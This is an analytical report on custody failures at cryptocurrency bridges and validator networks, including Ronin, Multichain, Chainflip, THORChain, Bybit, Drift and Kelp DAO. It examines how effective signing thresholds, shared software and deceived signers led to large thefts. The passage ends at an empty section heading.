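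Even the lowest count can be too high, because an attacker can combine different kinds of target. Suppose that under a 5-of-9 rule, one company owns three keys and six other companies own one each. One hosting firm runs the servers for two of those six companies, and every other key has its own host. A thief who attacks only owners must break into three companies, and a thief who attacks only hosts must break into four. But a thief who attacks both kinds needs only two break-ins, getting three keys from the large owner and two from the shared host.

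*Defining Decentralization* (2026) criticizes the Nakamoto coefficient more broadly for starting from node counts and leaving out the dependencies between the entities behind the nodes. The effective threshold has the same weakness if the list of control points is incomplete. Anyone who did not know about the allowlist would have calculated Ronin's effective threshold as two.

### What shared control does to the odds

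Suppose each of nine keys independently has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year. The chance that five particular keys are all stolen is 0.05 to the fifth power, or one in 3.2 million. There are 126 possible groups of five, and the other four keys all stay safe about 81% of the time, so the chance that exactly five keys are stolen is about 0.0032%. Including the cases where six or more are stolen raises it to 0.0033%.

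| Arrangement under a 5-of-9 rule | Yearly chance of losing the funds |
| --- | --- |
| Nine independent keys | 0.0033%, or 1 in 30,000 |
| The same, plus a 1% chance of one event that exposes five keys | 1.0%, or 1 in 100 |
| One party with a 5% risk controls four keys | 1.1%, or 1 in 88 |
| One party with a 5% risk controls five keys | 5%, or 1 in 20 |

The 1% event raises the risk about 300-fold. Such an event would only double the original risk if its yearly chance were one in 30,000, and a company probably could not show that about its own staff and servers. Adding key holders doesn't help if the same event can still expose enough keys. Moving from 5-of-9 to 11-of-21 cuts the risk to about one in 900 million when the keys are independent, but the risk is still 1% if the 1% event exposes 11 keys.

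The size of the increase depends on how likely each key is to be stolen. If each key has a 10% chance of theft, the same 1% event raises the risk only about 12-fold, because independent thefts were already more likely. As holders protect their individual keys better, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from whatever the keys have in common.

The bottom two rows correspond roughly to Ronin without and with the allowlist entry. Sky Mavis's four validators alone made theft about 340 times more likely than with nine independent keys, and the entry multiplied that by a little over four. Sky Mavis's deliberate choice to run four validators therefore raised the risk by a much larger factor than the forgotten entry did, although the entry made the March 2022 theft possible. The 5% in the last row is a minimum, since a party with five keys is a more attractive target than a party with one.

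Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, made the same kind of calculation for committees that can override a network's software. In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, Buterin (2025) assumed each member had a 10% chance of failing and found a 0.27% chance that at least four of seven would fail, compared with 0.0023% for at least six of eight. He warned that real members are not independent because they have "common mode failures", meaning they could collude, or someone could coerce or hack them all in the same way.

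### Multichain

Multichain was a bridge that used threshold signing, so the keys to its pools were supposed to exist only as shares on separate servers, or nodes. According to the Fantom Foundation, which developed the Fantom blockchain and later sued, Multichain's user agreement promised that these nodes were "incapable of one-person control". The quotation comes from the Singapore High Court's judgment in *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), which relies mainly on Fantom's account because Multichain took no part in the case.

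The only source for most of what happened at Multichain in 2023 is a statement its team issued that July, which Binance carried on its site. On 21 May, Chinese police took the chief executive, known as Zhaojun, from his home. The team contacted the node operators and learned that somebody had revoked their access. All the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could log in to. Police had also taken his computers, phones and hardware wallets, and the written phrases that restore lost keys.

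Users noticed on 24 May that some transfers were stuck, and on 30 May the team announced that it could not reach Zhaojun. On 4 June his family got into the cloud account with login details saved on his home computer. They let engineers use that computer to repair two parts of the bridge but gave them no wider access. The bridge kept accepting deposits for another month.

On 6 and 7 July, someone moved about $130 million from the bridge to unknown addresses. Zhaojun's sister told the team that the cloud platform's records showed a login from Kunming, China, followed by the transfers. On 9 July she moved assets still in the bridge to her own addresses, telling the team she was preserving them. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China* puts this second outflow at around $107 million. Police detained her on 13 July, and the team closed the bridge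 without knowing what had happened to the money she moved.

Nobody has publicly established who made the first transfer. The analysis firm Chainalysis thought that an outside hacker or an insider had gained control of the administrator keys, according to International Business Times' *MultiChain Abnormal Transfers Have The Markings Of A Rug Pull, Chainalysis Suggests*. Estimates of the total loss range from "over $210 million", in a notice by the Fantom Foundation, to $231 million, in *SoK*, the 2023 study of bridge security. Both figures presumably include what the sister moved.

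If the team's statement is right, Multichain's effective threshold was one. Whoever controlled the cloud account could shut out the node operators and reach every share, even though the operators had their own credentials and a published list of them would have suggested several independent parties. Zhaojun's family could get in with one home computer, and apparently the person who logged in from Kunming could get in too. The team also depended on that account, so it lost access to its own bridge when Zhaojun disappeared.

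Holders of Multichain's claims lost almost everything. Fantom's claims on three dollar-linked coins fell in value from $61,830 on 6 July to $3,209 by mid-September, and a witness told the court that even the remaining value reflected speculation on a partial recovery. The Singapore High Court awarded Fantom the difference, plus $2.1 million for other coins it had supplied, but did not rule on whether Fantom's allegations were true. Multichain went into liquidation in May 2025. In October 2025 a New York court ordered that three wallets stay frozen while the liquidators tried to recover $63 million of stolen USDC, according to The Block's *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators* (2025).

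### How much bridge loss came from captured keys

Ahmadvand and colleagues catalogued 72 bridge hacks that occurred between June 2021 and July 2026, with reported losses of $3.52 billion. For each hack, they checked whether the bridge's code did what its programmers had written it to do. If it did, they blamed the bridge's "security posture", meaning the people, keys, settings and outside systems around the code.

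| Cause | Hacks, 2021–22 | Hacks, 2023 to July 2026 | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thief obtained enough signing keys | 3 | 8 | $1,095 million |
| Thief obtained or misused an administrator's key | 2 | 8 | $176 million |
| Signers approved a forged event | 3 | 4 | $318 million |
| Thief hijacked the bridge's website | 1 | 0 | $0.2 million |
| Fault in the code | 18 | 25 | $1,933 million |

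Captured keys (the top two rows) account for 21 of the 72 hacks and 36% of the money. Thefts of signing keys were rare but averaged about $100 million each, compared with $45 million for faults in code. Ronin alone makes up over half of the signing-key total if the FBI's valuation is used.

Ahmadvand and colleagues emphasise instead that posture failures caused 88% of reported losses since 2023. That share covers not only stolen keys but also forged events, including a $292 million theft from the KelpDAO bridge in April 2026. Without KelpDAO the figure is 82%, and after subtracting recovered money it is 75%. Captured keys caused 16 of the 20 posture failures in that period. Faults in code remained more common, with 25 hacks, but cost much less.

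Sorting hacks this way takes judgement, as the researchers acknowledge, and their data lean towards large, reported thefts. The causes of key leaks are also often unclear. *SoK*, the 2024 review, notes that without proof one can only speculate whether a phisher stole a key or a founder used it, so "captured" covers both.

### Rules on outside key holders

The most detailed written rules against concentration apply to rollups, networks that process transactions outside Ethereum and record the results on it. Many have a security council, a multisig that can rewrite or override the network's code. L2BEAT, a research group that grades rollups, requires a council of at least eight members and a 75% signing threshold for its middle grade, Stage 1. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* counts all addresses belonging to one entity as a single member, then works out the fewest entities that can reach the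 threshold. The result is an effective threshold that counts only owners as points of control.

Buterin also requires that enough members to block a decision come from outside the main organisation. In a 6-of-8 council, three members can block a decision, so at least three must be outsiders. Base, a rollup run by the exchange Coinbase, lists the same condition in *Security Council*, and Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest* expresses it as at least 26% of members. By itself, this rule guarantees an effective threshold of only two, because five insiders on the 6-of-8 council need just one outsider to join them. Ronin would have met the rule in March 2022, when five of its nine validators belonged to outsiders and five were enough to block a decision. It would have failed L2BEAT's other tests, because its threshold of five of nine was only 56% and Sky Mavis's four validators would have counted as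 one member.

Separate bodies can also have the same members. Arbitrum once had a multisig with a high threshold that was meant to stop malicious upgrades by a 7-of-12 multisig, but both had the same 12 members. If seven of them agreed on an upgrade, the other five could not provide enough signatures to stop it, so the arrangement was only as secure as the 7-of-12 multisig alone, according to a governance proposal published on Tally.

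A high threshold can even weaken a council whose job is to stop another party. L2BEAT's *Stages update* describes how the foundation behind the rollup Optimism could, in theory, have submitted false records and emptied the bridge after seven days unless the 10-of-13 council intervened. The foundation could have blocked the council by bribing four members to do nothing, because the other nine could not reach the threshold. Under a 13-of-13 rule, it would have had to bribe only one member.

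Few networks meet the standard. Bankless reports that only eight of the 136 projects L2BEAT reviewed under its revised framework had reached Stage 1. According to L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026), phishing and malware often target multisig signers but have not yet succeeded against a security council. L2BEAT attributes much of this to elections, rotation, public identities and members who can check proposals for themselves. Not every council has these features. Taiko's team chose all nine members of its council, some of them employees. Scroll's council had 12 independent and technically skilled members, but the team still had control over the council and later dissolved it without a vote of the network's token holders.

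### What outsiders can check

All these rules depend on knowing who the key holders really are. *Statistical Confidence in Mining Power Estimates for PoW Blockchains* (2024) observes that two listed entities may secretly coordinate or be the same entity. *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations* adds that identity checks cannot show whether a council member acts for somebody else. Outsiders can therefore never verify that key holders are independent, but they can calculate an upper limit on the effective threshold, because an undiscovered link between holders can only lower it.

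An upper limit is still useful when it is low. Ahmadvand and colleagues tested whether public blockchain data would have revealed a dangerous setting before each of the 29 posture failures. It would have in 21 cases, which accounted for $1,339 million of the $1,589 million lost. Ronin and Multichain must be among the 21, because neither is among the listed exceptions. At Ronin, the test presumably detected a weakness other than the hidden allowlist entry.

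The test probably also gives some sound arrangements a bad mark. Because a threshold signature looks like one person's signature, a company that had really distributed its key shares could get the same bad mark as Multichain. This was the most common objection from operators of live bridges when the researchers showed them the results. The researchers kept such findings but marked them as cautionary. They had no comparison group of bridges that were never hacked, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

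Disclosure brings the upper limit on the number of independent parties closer to the true number. If a bridge publishes who owns, hosts and administers each key, anyone can look for repeated names. A false statement also gives users grounds to sue, though Fantom's case against Multichain shows that such a claim may be worth little once the money has gone. However, attackers can use the same list to choose targets. Scroll kept its record of each member's address internal, and L2BEAT accepts pseudonyms. Where identities remain unresolved, Ahmadvand and colleagues give a low mark and record independence as unknown.

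An audit can check the disclosures only if it covers custody. The security firm CertiK published audits of two pieces of Multichain's code in November 2022, and CertiK's *Multichain Collapse* says the 2023 loss was outside the scope of those audits. An auditor of the bridge's custody could have asked who owned the account behind each server, or suspended Zhaojun's access to see whether the nodes could still sign. On the Internet Computer, a blockchain network whose members vote on who may run its nodes, owners submit identity documents and a signed declaration. Assmann and Burri, who work for the foundation that supports the network, suggest checking roughly where a node is by measuring how quickly it responds. This could reveal that a server is in the wrong country, but not that two owners are paid by the same party.

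How key holders behave over time is also evidence of how independent they are. L2BEAT reports that Arbitrum's operator cannot count on any council member to sign automatically, and that members of Scroll's council often found mistakes in the team's instructions. Members who regularly object are unlikely to be under the team's control, although the same hacker could still compromise several of them.

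Expiring permissions are useful because they work even if nobody notices a problem. If Axie DAO's permission of November 2021 had expired after 30 days, Ronin's effective threshold would have returned to two before the new year. Optimism applies the idea to emergencies. Its foundation can act alone to pause the network, but the pause ends after six months, and the council can lift it sooner and revoke the foundation's power to pause. An expiry date would not have helped at Multichain, where one man had control because he owned the account that the servers ran on.

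## Many key holders running the same software

At Multichain, one man's cloud account gave access to every key share. Chainflip and THORChain, two networks that swap coins between blockchains, have no such account. Their validators belong to many operators with their own servers, and anyone who puts up a large enough deposit can apply to run one. But in 2026 one thief took $10.7 million from THORChain and another took $12.6 million from Chainflip, each acting alone with signatures that should have taken a dozen or more validators to produce.

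### Chainflip, November 2026

Chainflip holds users' coins in vaults, including one for bitcoin and one for assets on Ethereum. By design, about two-thirds of 150 validators must cooperate to sign a payment. Chainflip's *FROST Signature Scheme* gives the number as 100, and its *Governance & Security* gives it as 101. In September 2026 the network had only 128 validators, 14 of them belonging to one operator, according to Chainflip's *Proposal 008 Passed* (2026), so a two-thirds rule would have required about 86. The network also replaces its keys every three days, according to White, who runs the site Web3 Is Going Just Great. That should stop a thief from collecting key shares over months.

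On 20 November at 11:00 UTC, somebody registered a new validator with the minimum deposit of 20,500 FLIP, the network's own token. The new validator never joined the active validators or received a key share. But active validators have to communicate with candidates before admitting them, so at 11:07 their machines began accepting connections from it.

Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the company's best explanation of what happened next. The validator software uses a networking library, which is another developer's code for handling connections between machines. Chainflip thinks the library had a memory-safety flaw, a programming mistake that can let a stranger's message overwrite parts of a computer's memory and make it run the stranger's instructions. The attacker used the flaw to run code on validators' machines and copied the key shares stored there. With enough shares, they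 could sign payments on their own computer.

At 06:41 the next morning, less than 20 hours after the first connection, 122.9 bitcoin left the Bitcoin vault. Half an hour later the attacker emptied the Ethereum vault of ether, USDC and USDT, another dollar-pegged token. Every signature was valid, though the validators had never communicated to produce them.

### Alarms that nobody answered

Chainflip's monitor detected both thefts. It posted a warning about the Bitcoin vault at 06:49 and one about the Ethereum vault at 07:19. Both went only to an internal channel, because the team was still evaluating the monitor, which had raised false alarms before. A team member alerted others in a chat at 07:41, and the first person able to respond came online at 07:52. The team then forced the network to change its keys ahead of schedule, which took until 08:21, and had paused swaps, deposits and withdrawals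 by 08:31.

A perfect response to the warning could have saved at most about $5.5 million. The first public estimates of the loss, about $4.9 million, apparently covered only the Ethereum vault, which leaves about $7.7 million in bitcoin. Roughly $7.1 million of that bitcoin was gone before the monitor posted anything. These figures don't support the claim in Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* that the unanswered warning was the most expensive part of the incident, more so than the bug.

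A merely prompt response might have saved much less. The first warning came 22 minutes before the Ethereum theft, and the team needed 29 minutes to change the keys once somebody started work. To save the Ethereum vault, the team would have had to freeze its contract before changing the keys. It froze the contract at 10:00, two hours after the first responder arrived.

The key change did not protect all the bitcoin either. At 11:24 the attacker used the old key to take another 10.5 bitcoin, worth about $600,000. On Ethereum, a contract stores the vault's current key, and the outgoing validators approve its replacement, as Chainflip's *System Overview* describes. Bitcoin has no such contract, so anyone with the old key can spend the coins at its address until somebody moves them to a new one. Chainflip's emergency pause stops the network's own outgoing payments but not a thief who has the key,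 so it may have delayed a rescue of those coins without protecting them.

### What Chainflip has yet to confirm

Anyone can verify the payments and the valid signatures on the blockchains, but everything about how the attacker got the shares comes from Chainflip, which wrote that it had not yet fully confirmed some steps. It did not name the library or say how many machines the attacker entered. It may have a good reason not to name the library, since doing so could expose any other projects that use it before they have a fix. Chainflip also has an interest in blaming outside code, because it chose and shipped that code, although nothing published so far contradicts its account.

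Chainflip labelled its 23 November report "Part 1", but no second part seems to have appeared by early December. On 27 November, EconoTimes' *Chainflip Quantifies $12.6 Million Vault Theft, Treatment Terms Unpublished* (2026) reported that Chainflip was still working out which users had lost money and how much.

If the account is right, Chainflip had foreseen this kind of theft. It advertised its threshold signatures as having "No Single Point of Failure", but warned in its technical documentation that a flaw in software common to the validators could expose many keys at once. It called this an "accepted risk", arguing that modern server design should make it impossible to break into over 100 separate machines, and that anyone who knew of such a flaw, for instance in a popular version of Linux, would use it against bigger targets.

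Neither reason is very convincing. If a hundred machines run the same code and accept connections from the same stranger, an attack that works on one should work on the rest. The argument about bigger targets applies to widely used software such as Linux, but not much to a less common library inside a validator program, where a vault of $12.6 million may well be the biggest target. Chainflip also regarded server security as mainly the operators' responsibility, but an operator who installed every Linux update would still have been running the library that came with Chainflip's software.

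### THORChain, May 2026

Rekt's *THORChain* noted that Chainflip was one of several services that kept running in May, when THORChain had to stop after a theft of its own. THORChain divides its validators among several vaults, each with its own key. About two-thirds of a vault's members must sign, or 12 in a vault of 18.

On 13 May the network admitted a new validator and assigned it at random to one of the vaults. The validator's operator had put up about 635,000 RUNE, the network's token. THORChain (2026) presumes that the operator was a person who had joined the developers' chat server on 1 May and asked impatiently how to get a validator admitted. On 15 May, about $10.7 million left that vault without the members' approval.

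The new member learned the other validators' key shares by taking part in signing with them, without anyone breaking into their machines, and deliberately spoiled 864 signing rounds in the process.

THORChain used a signing scheme called GG20, in which each pair of validators has to multiply two secret numbers without revealing them. THORChain's second report on the theft (2026) compares the method to a lockbox. One validator locks a secret number in a box and hands it to a partner. Without opening the box, the partner multiplies the number by their own secret and adds a random number to disguise the result. The first validator then unlocks the box and reads the result, but cannot work out the partner's secret from it.

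The lock is a very large number that should be the product of exactly two large primes. The attacker made one of the right size by multiplying many primes, nearly all of them small. The other validators accepted it because there is no quick way to tell how many primes were multiplied to make a number that large. Two other faults in the software let the attacker send an improper number in the box and remove the partner's disguise. Each exchange then revealed the remainder when the partner's secret is divided by one of the small primes.

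A few remainders are enough to identify a number. Suppose a secret lies between 0 and 104. If it leaves 1 when divided by 3, 35 candidates remain. If it also leaves 2 when divided by 5, seven remain. If it also leaves 3 when divided by 7, it must be 52. Real key shares are up to 78 digits long, but THORChain's security team estimated in a third report that around 16 exchanges would reveal one.

The leak came in the exchange just before each failure, not from the failure itself. The attacker then spoiled the round so that the members would retry the same transaction and repeat the exchange. This happened about once every four minutes for two and a half days. Validators often fail for innocent reasons, such as a slow connection, and the network charges only a small penalty, which the attacker paid. By 15 May the attacker had enough shares to rebuild the vault's key.

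### Patches that already existed

THORChain had copied its signing software from a Binance library and then maintained its copy separately. Binance fixed two of the three faults in August 2023 and the third in 2024. THORChain adopted fixes for all three only after the theft.

Its developers had looked at the faults and judged each one harmless alone. The only one that researchers had publicly discussed, the malformed lock, gave an attacker about a one in 131,000 chance of learning anything useful in a signing session. At those odds, 864 sessions would have had less than a 1% chance of producing a leak. The other two faults made a leak certain, and nobody had published the combination before the theft. THORChain therefore calls the attack a zero-day, meaning one that defenders could not have known about.

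The audit firm QuillAudits is more critical, describing a library three years behind on security releases, with a type of flaw that had been public since 2023. Its argument is the stronger one, although it sells audits. THORChain's own security team found that fixing any one of the three faults would have stopped the attack, so the updates would have protected the vault even though nobody yet knew about it.

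THORChain had reasons to delay repairs to the old scheme. The security team pointed out that changing cryptographic code is itself a risk, and THORChain was about to replace the whole scheme. In November 2025 it had hired Silence Laboratories to build a version of a newer one, DKLS, for delivery in the first half of 2026. Work on the replacement made repairs seem less urgent, but the theft happened before it was ready. Six weeks before the theft, THORChain had also suspended its rewards for people who report bugs, because low-quality submissions written with AI were taking up too much of the team's time.

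It is unclear how many people could repeat such an attack. In *Ledger CTO Flags MPC Risk After THORChain's $10.8M Vault Hit*, Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the wallet maker Ledger, warned that AI tools for finding flaws may be making validator networks easier to attack. When THORChain's team tried to reproduce the theft with the best AI models available, it still needed two cryptographers working around the clock, even though the team knew where to look. That was in mid-2026, and newer models may require less expert help.

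### Why THORChain lost only one vault

The attacker's validator belonged to one vault and could learn only the shares of that vault's key. There were four other vaults according to THORChain, or five according to Rekt. To rob one of them, the attacker would have needed a second validator, with another deposit worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the luck to have it placed in a different vault. Coins on Solana and some other blockchains were safe in any case, because THORChain protected them with a signature scheme that does not use the lockbox.

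The network's automatic defences helped little. Before signing a payment, each validator checks whether it would leave the vault short and refuses if so. The attacker signed alone, so no other validator could refuse. A second check compares the vault's actual balance with what it should hold. It raised the alarm within minutes, but the money had already gone. Blockworks reports that trading and outgoing payments stopped within eight minutes, whereas THORChain says the automatic halts on six blockchains took 52 minutes. The difference matters little because the attacker had no key to any other vault. Validators also stopped admitting new members, which kept the attacker from leaving the network or sending in a second validator.

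At Chainflip, by contrast, the same validators protected every vault. An attacker who got into one machine presumably found shares of both the Bitcoin and Ethereum keys, which would explain how both vaults fell within half an hour.

### The outsider and the member

Both thefts appear on the blockchain as a valid signature that the network had never requested. The effective threshold was one in both cases, because a flaw shared by all the validators gave the thief every share they needed. But the flaws were in different places, so a network could fix one and still be vulnerable to the other.

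The Chainflip attacker was an outsider who took no part in signing. As far as anyone knows, the signing scheme, which *RFC 9591* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues) specifies, worked correctly. A mathematical proof that the cryptographic code was free of errors would not have saved the vaults. Narula (2026) makes the same point about the September 2026 hack of the Liquid network, where the bug was in a cache, a temporary store of results. Narula doubts that anybody in cryptocurrency verifies the databases, file systems, caches and networking code around the cryptography.

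The THORChain attacker was a member of the vault and didn't need to break into a server. The signing software leaked the other operators' key shares in response to requests that looked normal, so operators could have lost their shares even if their machines were perfectly secure. Rekt reports that the network confiscated part of the deposit of everyone securing the vault.

Deposits are supposed to make dishonesty unprofitable. Chainflip aimed to keep the contents of its vaults worth less than the deposits of two-thirds of its validators, so that any group large enough to steal would lose more than it gained. That reasoning holds only if a thief has to own the validators whose key shares they use. The Chainflip thief risked a single minimum deposit, and the THORChain thief risked a few hundred thousand dollars to take $10.7 million.

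Regular key changes helped neither network. Chainflip changes its keys every three days, and its attacker needed less than a day. THORChain's keys also last about three days, and its attacker took two and a half days, so a shorter cycle would have forced them to work faster and more conspicuously. But THORChain changes its keys by rotating its validators, and that rotation let the attacker in, although THORChain's documentation presents it as a protection against capture by a fixed group.

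### Running different programs

The obvious remedy for a shared flaw is for validators to run programs written by different teams. Suppose any 100 of 150 validators can sign, and each year each program has a 5% chance of a flaw that lets a thief copy all the shares on the machines running it, and a separate 5% chance of a flaw that makes those machines stop working.

| Programs in use | Shares exposed by one flaw | Yearly chance of theft | Yearly chance of a standstill |
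| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 150 | 5% | 5% |
| Two, on 75 machines each | 75 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Three, on 50 machines each | 50 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

If 150 validators are split evenly between two programs and 100 must sign, a thief has to break both programs, but a breakdown in either leaves only 75 validators, too few to sign. An even split among three programs gives good protection against both theft and breakdowns, because any two programs together have exactly the 100 validators required. An uneven split weakens this protection. If 100 validators run the most popular program, a flaw in it is enough for theft.

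Some evidence suggests that separate teams make different mistakes. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) describes a flaw that let one malicious member make a shared key unusable. Chainflip's version of the signing code was immune because it had an extra precaution that the auditors had never seen before. But that precaution was in the signing code, and the 2026 attacker got in through the networking library. Against such an attacker, three programs that all use the same library would give no more protection than one.

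The main objection is that every added program has its own flaws, and a new program probably has more flaws than one that has survived years of attacks. If the two additional programs in the example each had a 20% chance of a flaw that exposes shares, the chance of theft would be 5.6%, slightly worse than with the original program alone. Adding programs therefore helps only if they are nearly as secure as the original.

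The additional programs may not be secure. In October 2023, Trail of Bits audited the Silence Laboratories library for DKLS, one of the first usable versions of that scheme, and found serious flaws that could have let an attacker destroy keys. Silence Laboratories, the firm THORChain later hired, fixed them promptly. The audit supports the objection that more programs add risk, but it also shows that a review before launch can remove some of that risk. A network that cannot afford several careful reviews is probably better off running one program and keeping it up to date, which THORChain did not do.

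### Two schemes, alarms and smaller vaults

THORChain is exploring a stricter arrangement, in which every payment from a vault requires two keys, each protected by a different type of cryptography. This would have stopped the theft of May 2026, because the attacker's method worked against only one type. It would not have stopped the Chainflip attacker if each validator kept its shares of both keys on one machine. The arrangement also has a blocking number of one, since losing either key freezes the vault. With the 5% figures used above, theft and a standstill would each be as likely as with two programs.

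Monitoring failed rounds takes much less effort. The attacker caused an unusually large number of failures, and THORChain is now building a monitor that counts them for each validator. If the 864 failures came at an even pace, an alarm set at 50 would have gone off after about three and a half hours. But the limit is hard to set. If 16 exchanges can reveal a share, a careful attacker might learn several shares before the fiftieth failure, while a much lower limit would also flag honest validators with bad connections. Chainflip's experience shows what happens to an alarm that is often wrong. Counting failures also would not have exposed the attack on Chainflip, where the attacker spoiled no rounds.

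THORChain has also proposed that accounts reach a minimum age before they can operate a validator, and that new validators start in small vaults and earn access to larger ones. Both rules would slow an intruder and give developers more time to fix known flaws. However, an attacker can prepare accounts in advance, and the May attacker had already waited nearly two weeks to get in.

Smaller vaults limit how much can be lost through a single key, and this is the only protection that demonstrably worked in either theft. An outsider who can exploit a flaw in every machine can still empty the vaults one after another. Smaller vaults also need fewer signers, which can make each one easier to take over. Someone who controls 45 of 90 validators can steal nothing if all 90 guard one vault and 60 must sign. If the network divides the 90 at random into five vaults of 18, each with a threshold of 12,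 that person has about a 9% chance of controlling any particular vault, and a new chance every time the network reshuffles its members.

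## Genuine approvals given on false information

At Bybit in 2025, and at Drift and Kelp DAO in April 2026, the rightful holders kept their keys but approved the thefts themselves because they had false information about what they were signing. About $2.1 billion was lost in these three thefts. The thieves at Ronin, Harmony, Chainflip and THORChain had instead obtained other people's signing power.

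An m-of-n rule counts approvals but does not check that each key holder learned independently what the transaction would do, so the approvals of three people who sign after reading the same falsified screen all count.

### Bybit's signers and the Safe website

On 21 February 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer from its cold wallet, which held 401,347 ether. The transaction gave thieves control of the wallet, and they emptied it. Five days later the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea's TraderTraitor campaign.

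Bybit's multisig wallet required at least three signatures. The signers prepared and reviewed transactions on a website run by Safe, the wallet's supplier, and the thieves attacked that website. According to Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, they tricked a Safe developer earlier in February and stole session tokens, the temporary credentials that keep a computer logged in. The tokens let the thieves into Safe's cloud account without a second login check, and the thieves worked during the developer's normal hours to avoid attention. On 19 February, public web archives captured a clean version of a Safe file and a later version with malicious code. Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* reports that investigators had found no sign of a break-in at Bybit.

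The security firm Sygnia found that the malicious code activated for only two contract addresses, Bybit's and one that probably belonged to the thieves, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. Safe's other customers would therefore have noticed nothing. The thieves restored clean files two minutes after the theft.

*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs what the code did. When a Bybit signer went to approve a transaction, the code saved a copy of it and sent the thieves' transaction to the signer's own wallet to sign instead. It then restored the original details and attached the new signature to them. From this, Rivas and colleagues inferred that the next signer probably also saw the intended transfer on the website.

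A Safe wallet consists of two contracts. One holds the money and stores the address of the other, which contains the rules, including the number of signatures required. The thieves' transaction made the wallet run a short piece of their code with the wallet's authority. The code was named "transfer" but moved no tokens. It replaced the stored address with the address of a contract the thieves had written, so the wallet no longer required three signatures.

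The signers had one chance to notice. They approved the transaction on hardware wallets, small devices that keep a key away from the computer, and these received the real transaction. Some hardware wallets display a transaction's fields, while others show only a code that nobody can interpret. On a device that displayed the fields, the destination address would have been unfamiliar and a setting called "operation" would have read 1 instead of the usual 0. The rest was a long string of characters, and Bybit had made a legitimate transaction with the same setting in January. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers did not check carefully and that designers should expect this. The second conclusion seems more useful, since the security of a wallet holding $1.5 billion should not depend on someone noticing one changed digit.

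### Drift's approvals, signed in advance

Drift is an exchange on the Solana blockchain. Any two of the five members of its Security Council could use the exchange's administrative powers, including appointing a new administrator, listing new assets and changing withdrawal limits. On 1 April 2026 an attacker used approvals obtained earlier from two members to take funds from the exchange. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) puts the loss at $285.3 million.

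A Solana transaction normally includes a code from a recent block and expires about a minute after signing if nobody submits it. People who sign offline or want to submit later can instead use a durable nonce, a number stored in a special account. The transaction then includes that number and stays valid until somebody changes it. A member who regrets signing such a transaction cannot withdraw the signature unless they also control the account.

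On 23 March, four of these accounts appeared, two tied to council members and two to the attacker. Drift blamed "transaction misrepresentation", which suggests the members thought they were approving something routine but does not specify what they saw. The attackers had been preparing for months. In a statement reposted on ibw.se.ro, Drift said people posing as a trading firm had approached its contributors at a conference in autumn 2025 and kept meeting them in person, in several countries, over the next six months.

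On 27 March Drift replaced four of the five council members in a planned change that invalidated the approvals the attacker had collected. The change also removed a delay on administrative actions, typically 24 to 72 hours, according to Range's *Inside the Drift Exploit*. Rekt's *Drift Protocol* says the threshold also fell from three signatures to two, whereas BlockSec treats two as already sufficient on 23 March. If Rekt is right, the attacker was one approval short before Drift's change removed the need for a third.

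The attacker had two approvals from the new council within days. By 30 March there was a durable nonce account tied to one of the new members. The published timelines mention only one such account, so the other approval may have come from the member who had stayed on. BlockSec suggests the handover helped the attacker, because members expect administrative requests during one. New members would also have had little idea what a normal request looked like.

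On 1 April Drift made a small test withdrawal from its insurance fund. About a minute later the attacker submitted both signed transactions. One proposed a new administrator and recorded an approval, and the other added the second approval and carried out the change. The whole process took seconds because there was no waiting period.

The new administrator then listed CarbonVote Token, which the attacker had created, as collateral for loans. Its only real market was a pool worth about $500, where the attacker had traded with themselves to produce a price near $1. The attacker used a price feed they controlled, raised the withdrawal limits, and borrowed real assets against the worthless token in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes. *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* (c4lvin, 2026) notes that several firms had audited Drift's contracts and that the contracts worked as designed. The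 audits did not cover how council members decided what to sign.

The attacker's identity is less certain than in the Bybit hack. Drift first named UNC4736, a group linked to the North Korean state, as the attacker, according to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026). Solana Hub's *Drift Recovery Relaunch Update* reports that the security firm Mandiant later attributed the theft to a group it calls UNC6862.

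### Kelp's single verifier

At Kelp DAO, the signer was a machine, so nobody had to deceive a person into signing. Kelp issues rsETH, a token backed by ether, and used a messaging system from the company LayerZero to move it between blockchains. Each application on that system chooses one or more verifiers, which confirm that a transfer took place on one chain before a contract on another chain releases tokens. Kelp's bridge required only one verifier, which LayerZero ran.

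That verifier was itself a multisig, with several servers that each signed. But LayerZero held all their keys, and the servers got their data about other blockchains from the same sources, which were servers run by LayerZero and others belonging to an outside provider. According to LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), the attacker tricked a LayerZero developer into downloading malicious code on 6 March. The attacker used the developer's stolen login to explore the company's cloud systems from 30 March, and between 16 and 18 April altered the software running on two of the data servers. These two servers then returned false data to the verifier but correct data to everyone else, including LayerZero's own monitoring tools.

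The outside provider's servers were still sending the verifier correct data. At 16:30 UTC on 18 April, the attacker flooded them with so much traffic that they stopped responding. LayerZero had programmed the verifier to continue with whatever sources remained, which left only the two corrupted servers. At 17:35, the contract on Ethereum accepted a signed confirmation of a transfer that had never happened and released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. Investigators found no sign that the attacker had taken any signing key.

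In April, LayerZero described the two corrupted servers as independent, on separate clusters with no direct connection. Its May report shows that this separation gave little protection, because both servers could be reached through one developer's login.

Kelp's emergency multisig paused its contracts 46 minutes after the theft. The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026) reports that attempts to take another 40,000 rsETH, worth about $100 million, failed five and seven minutes after the pause.

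### Who was responsible for using one verifier

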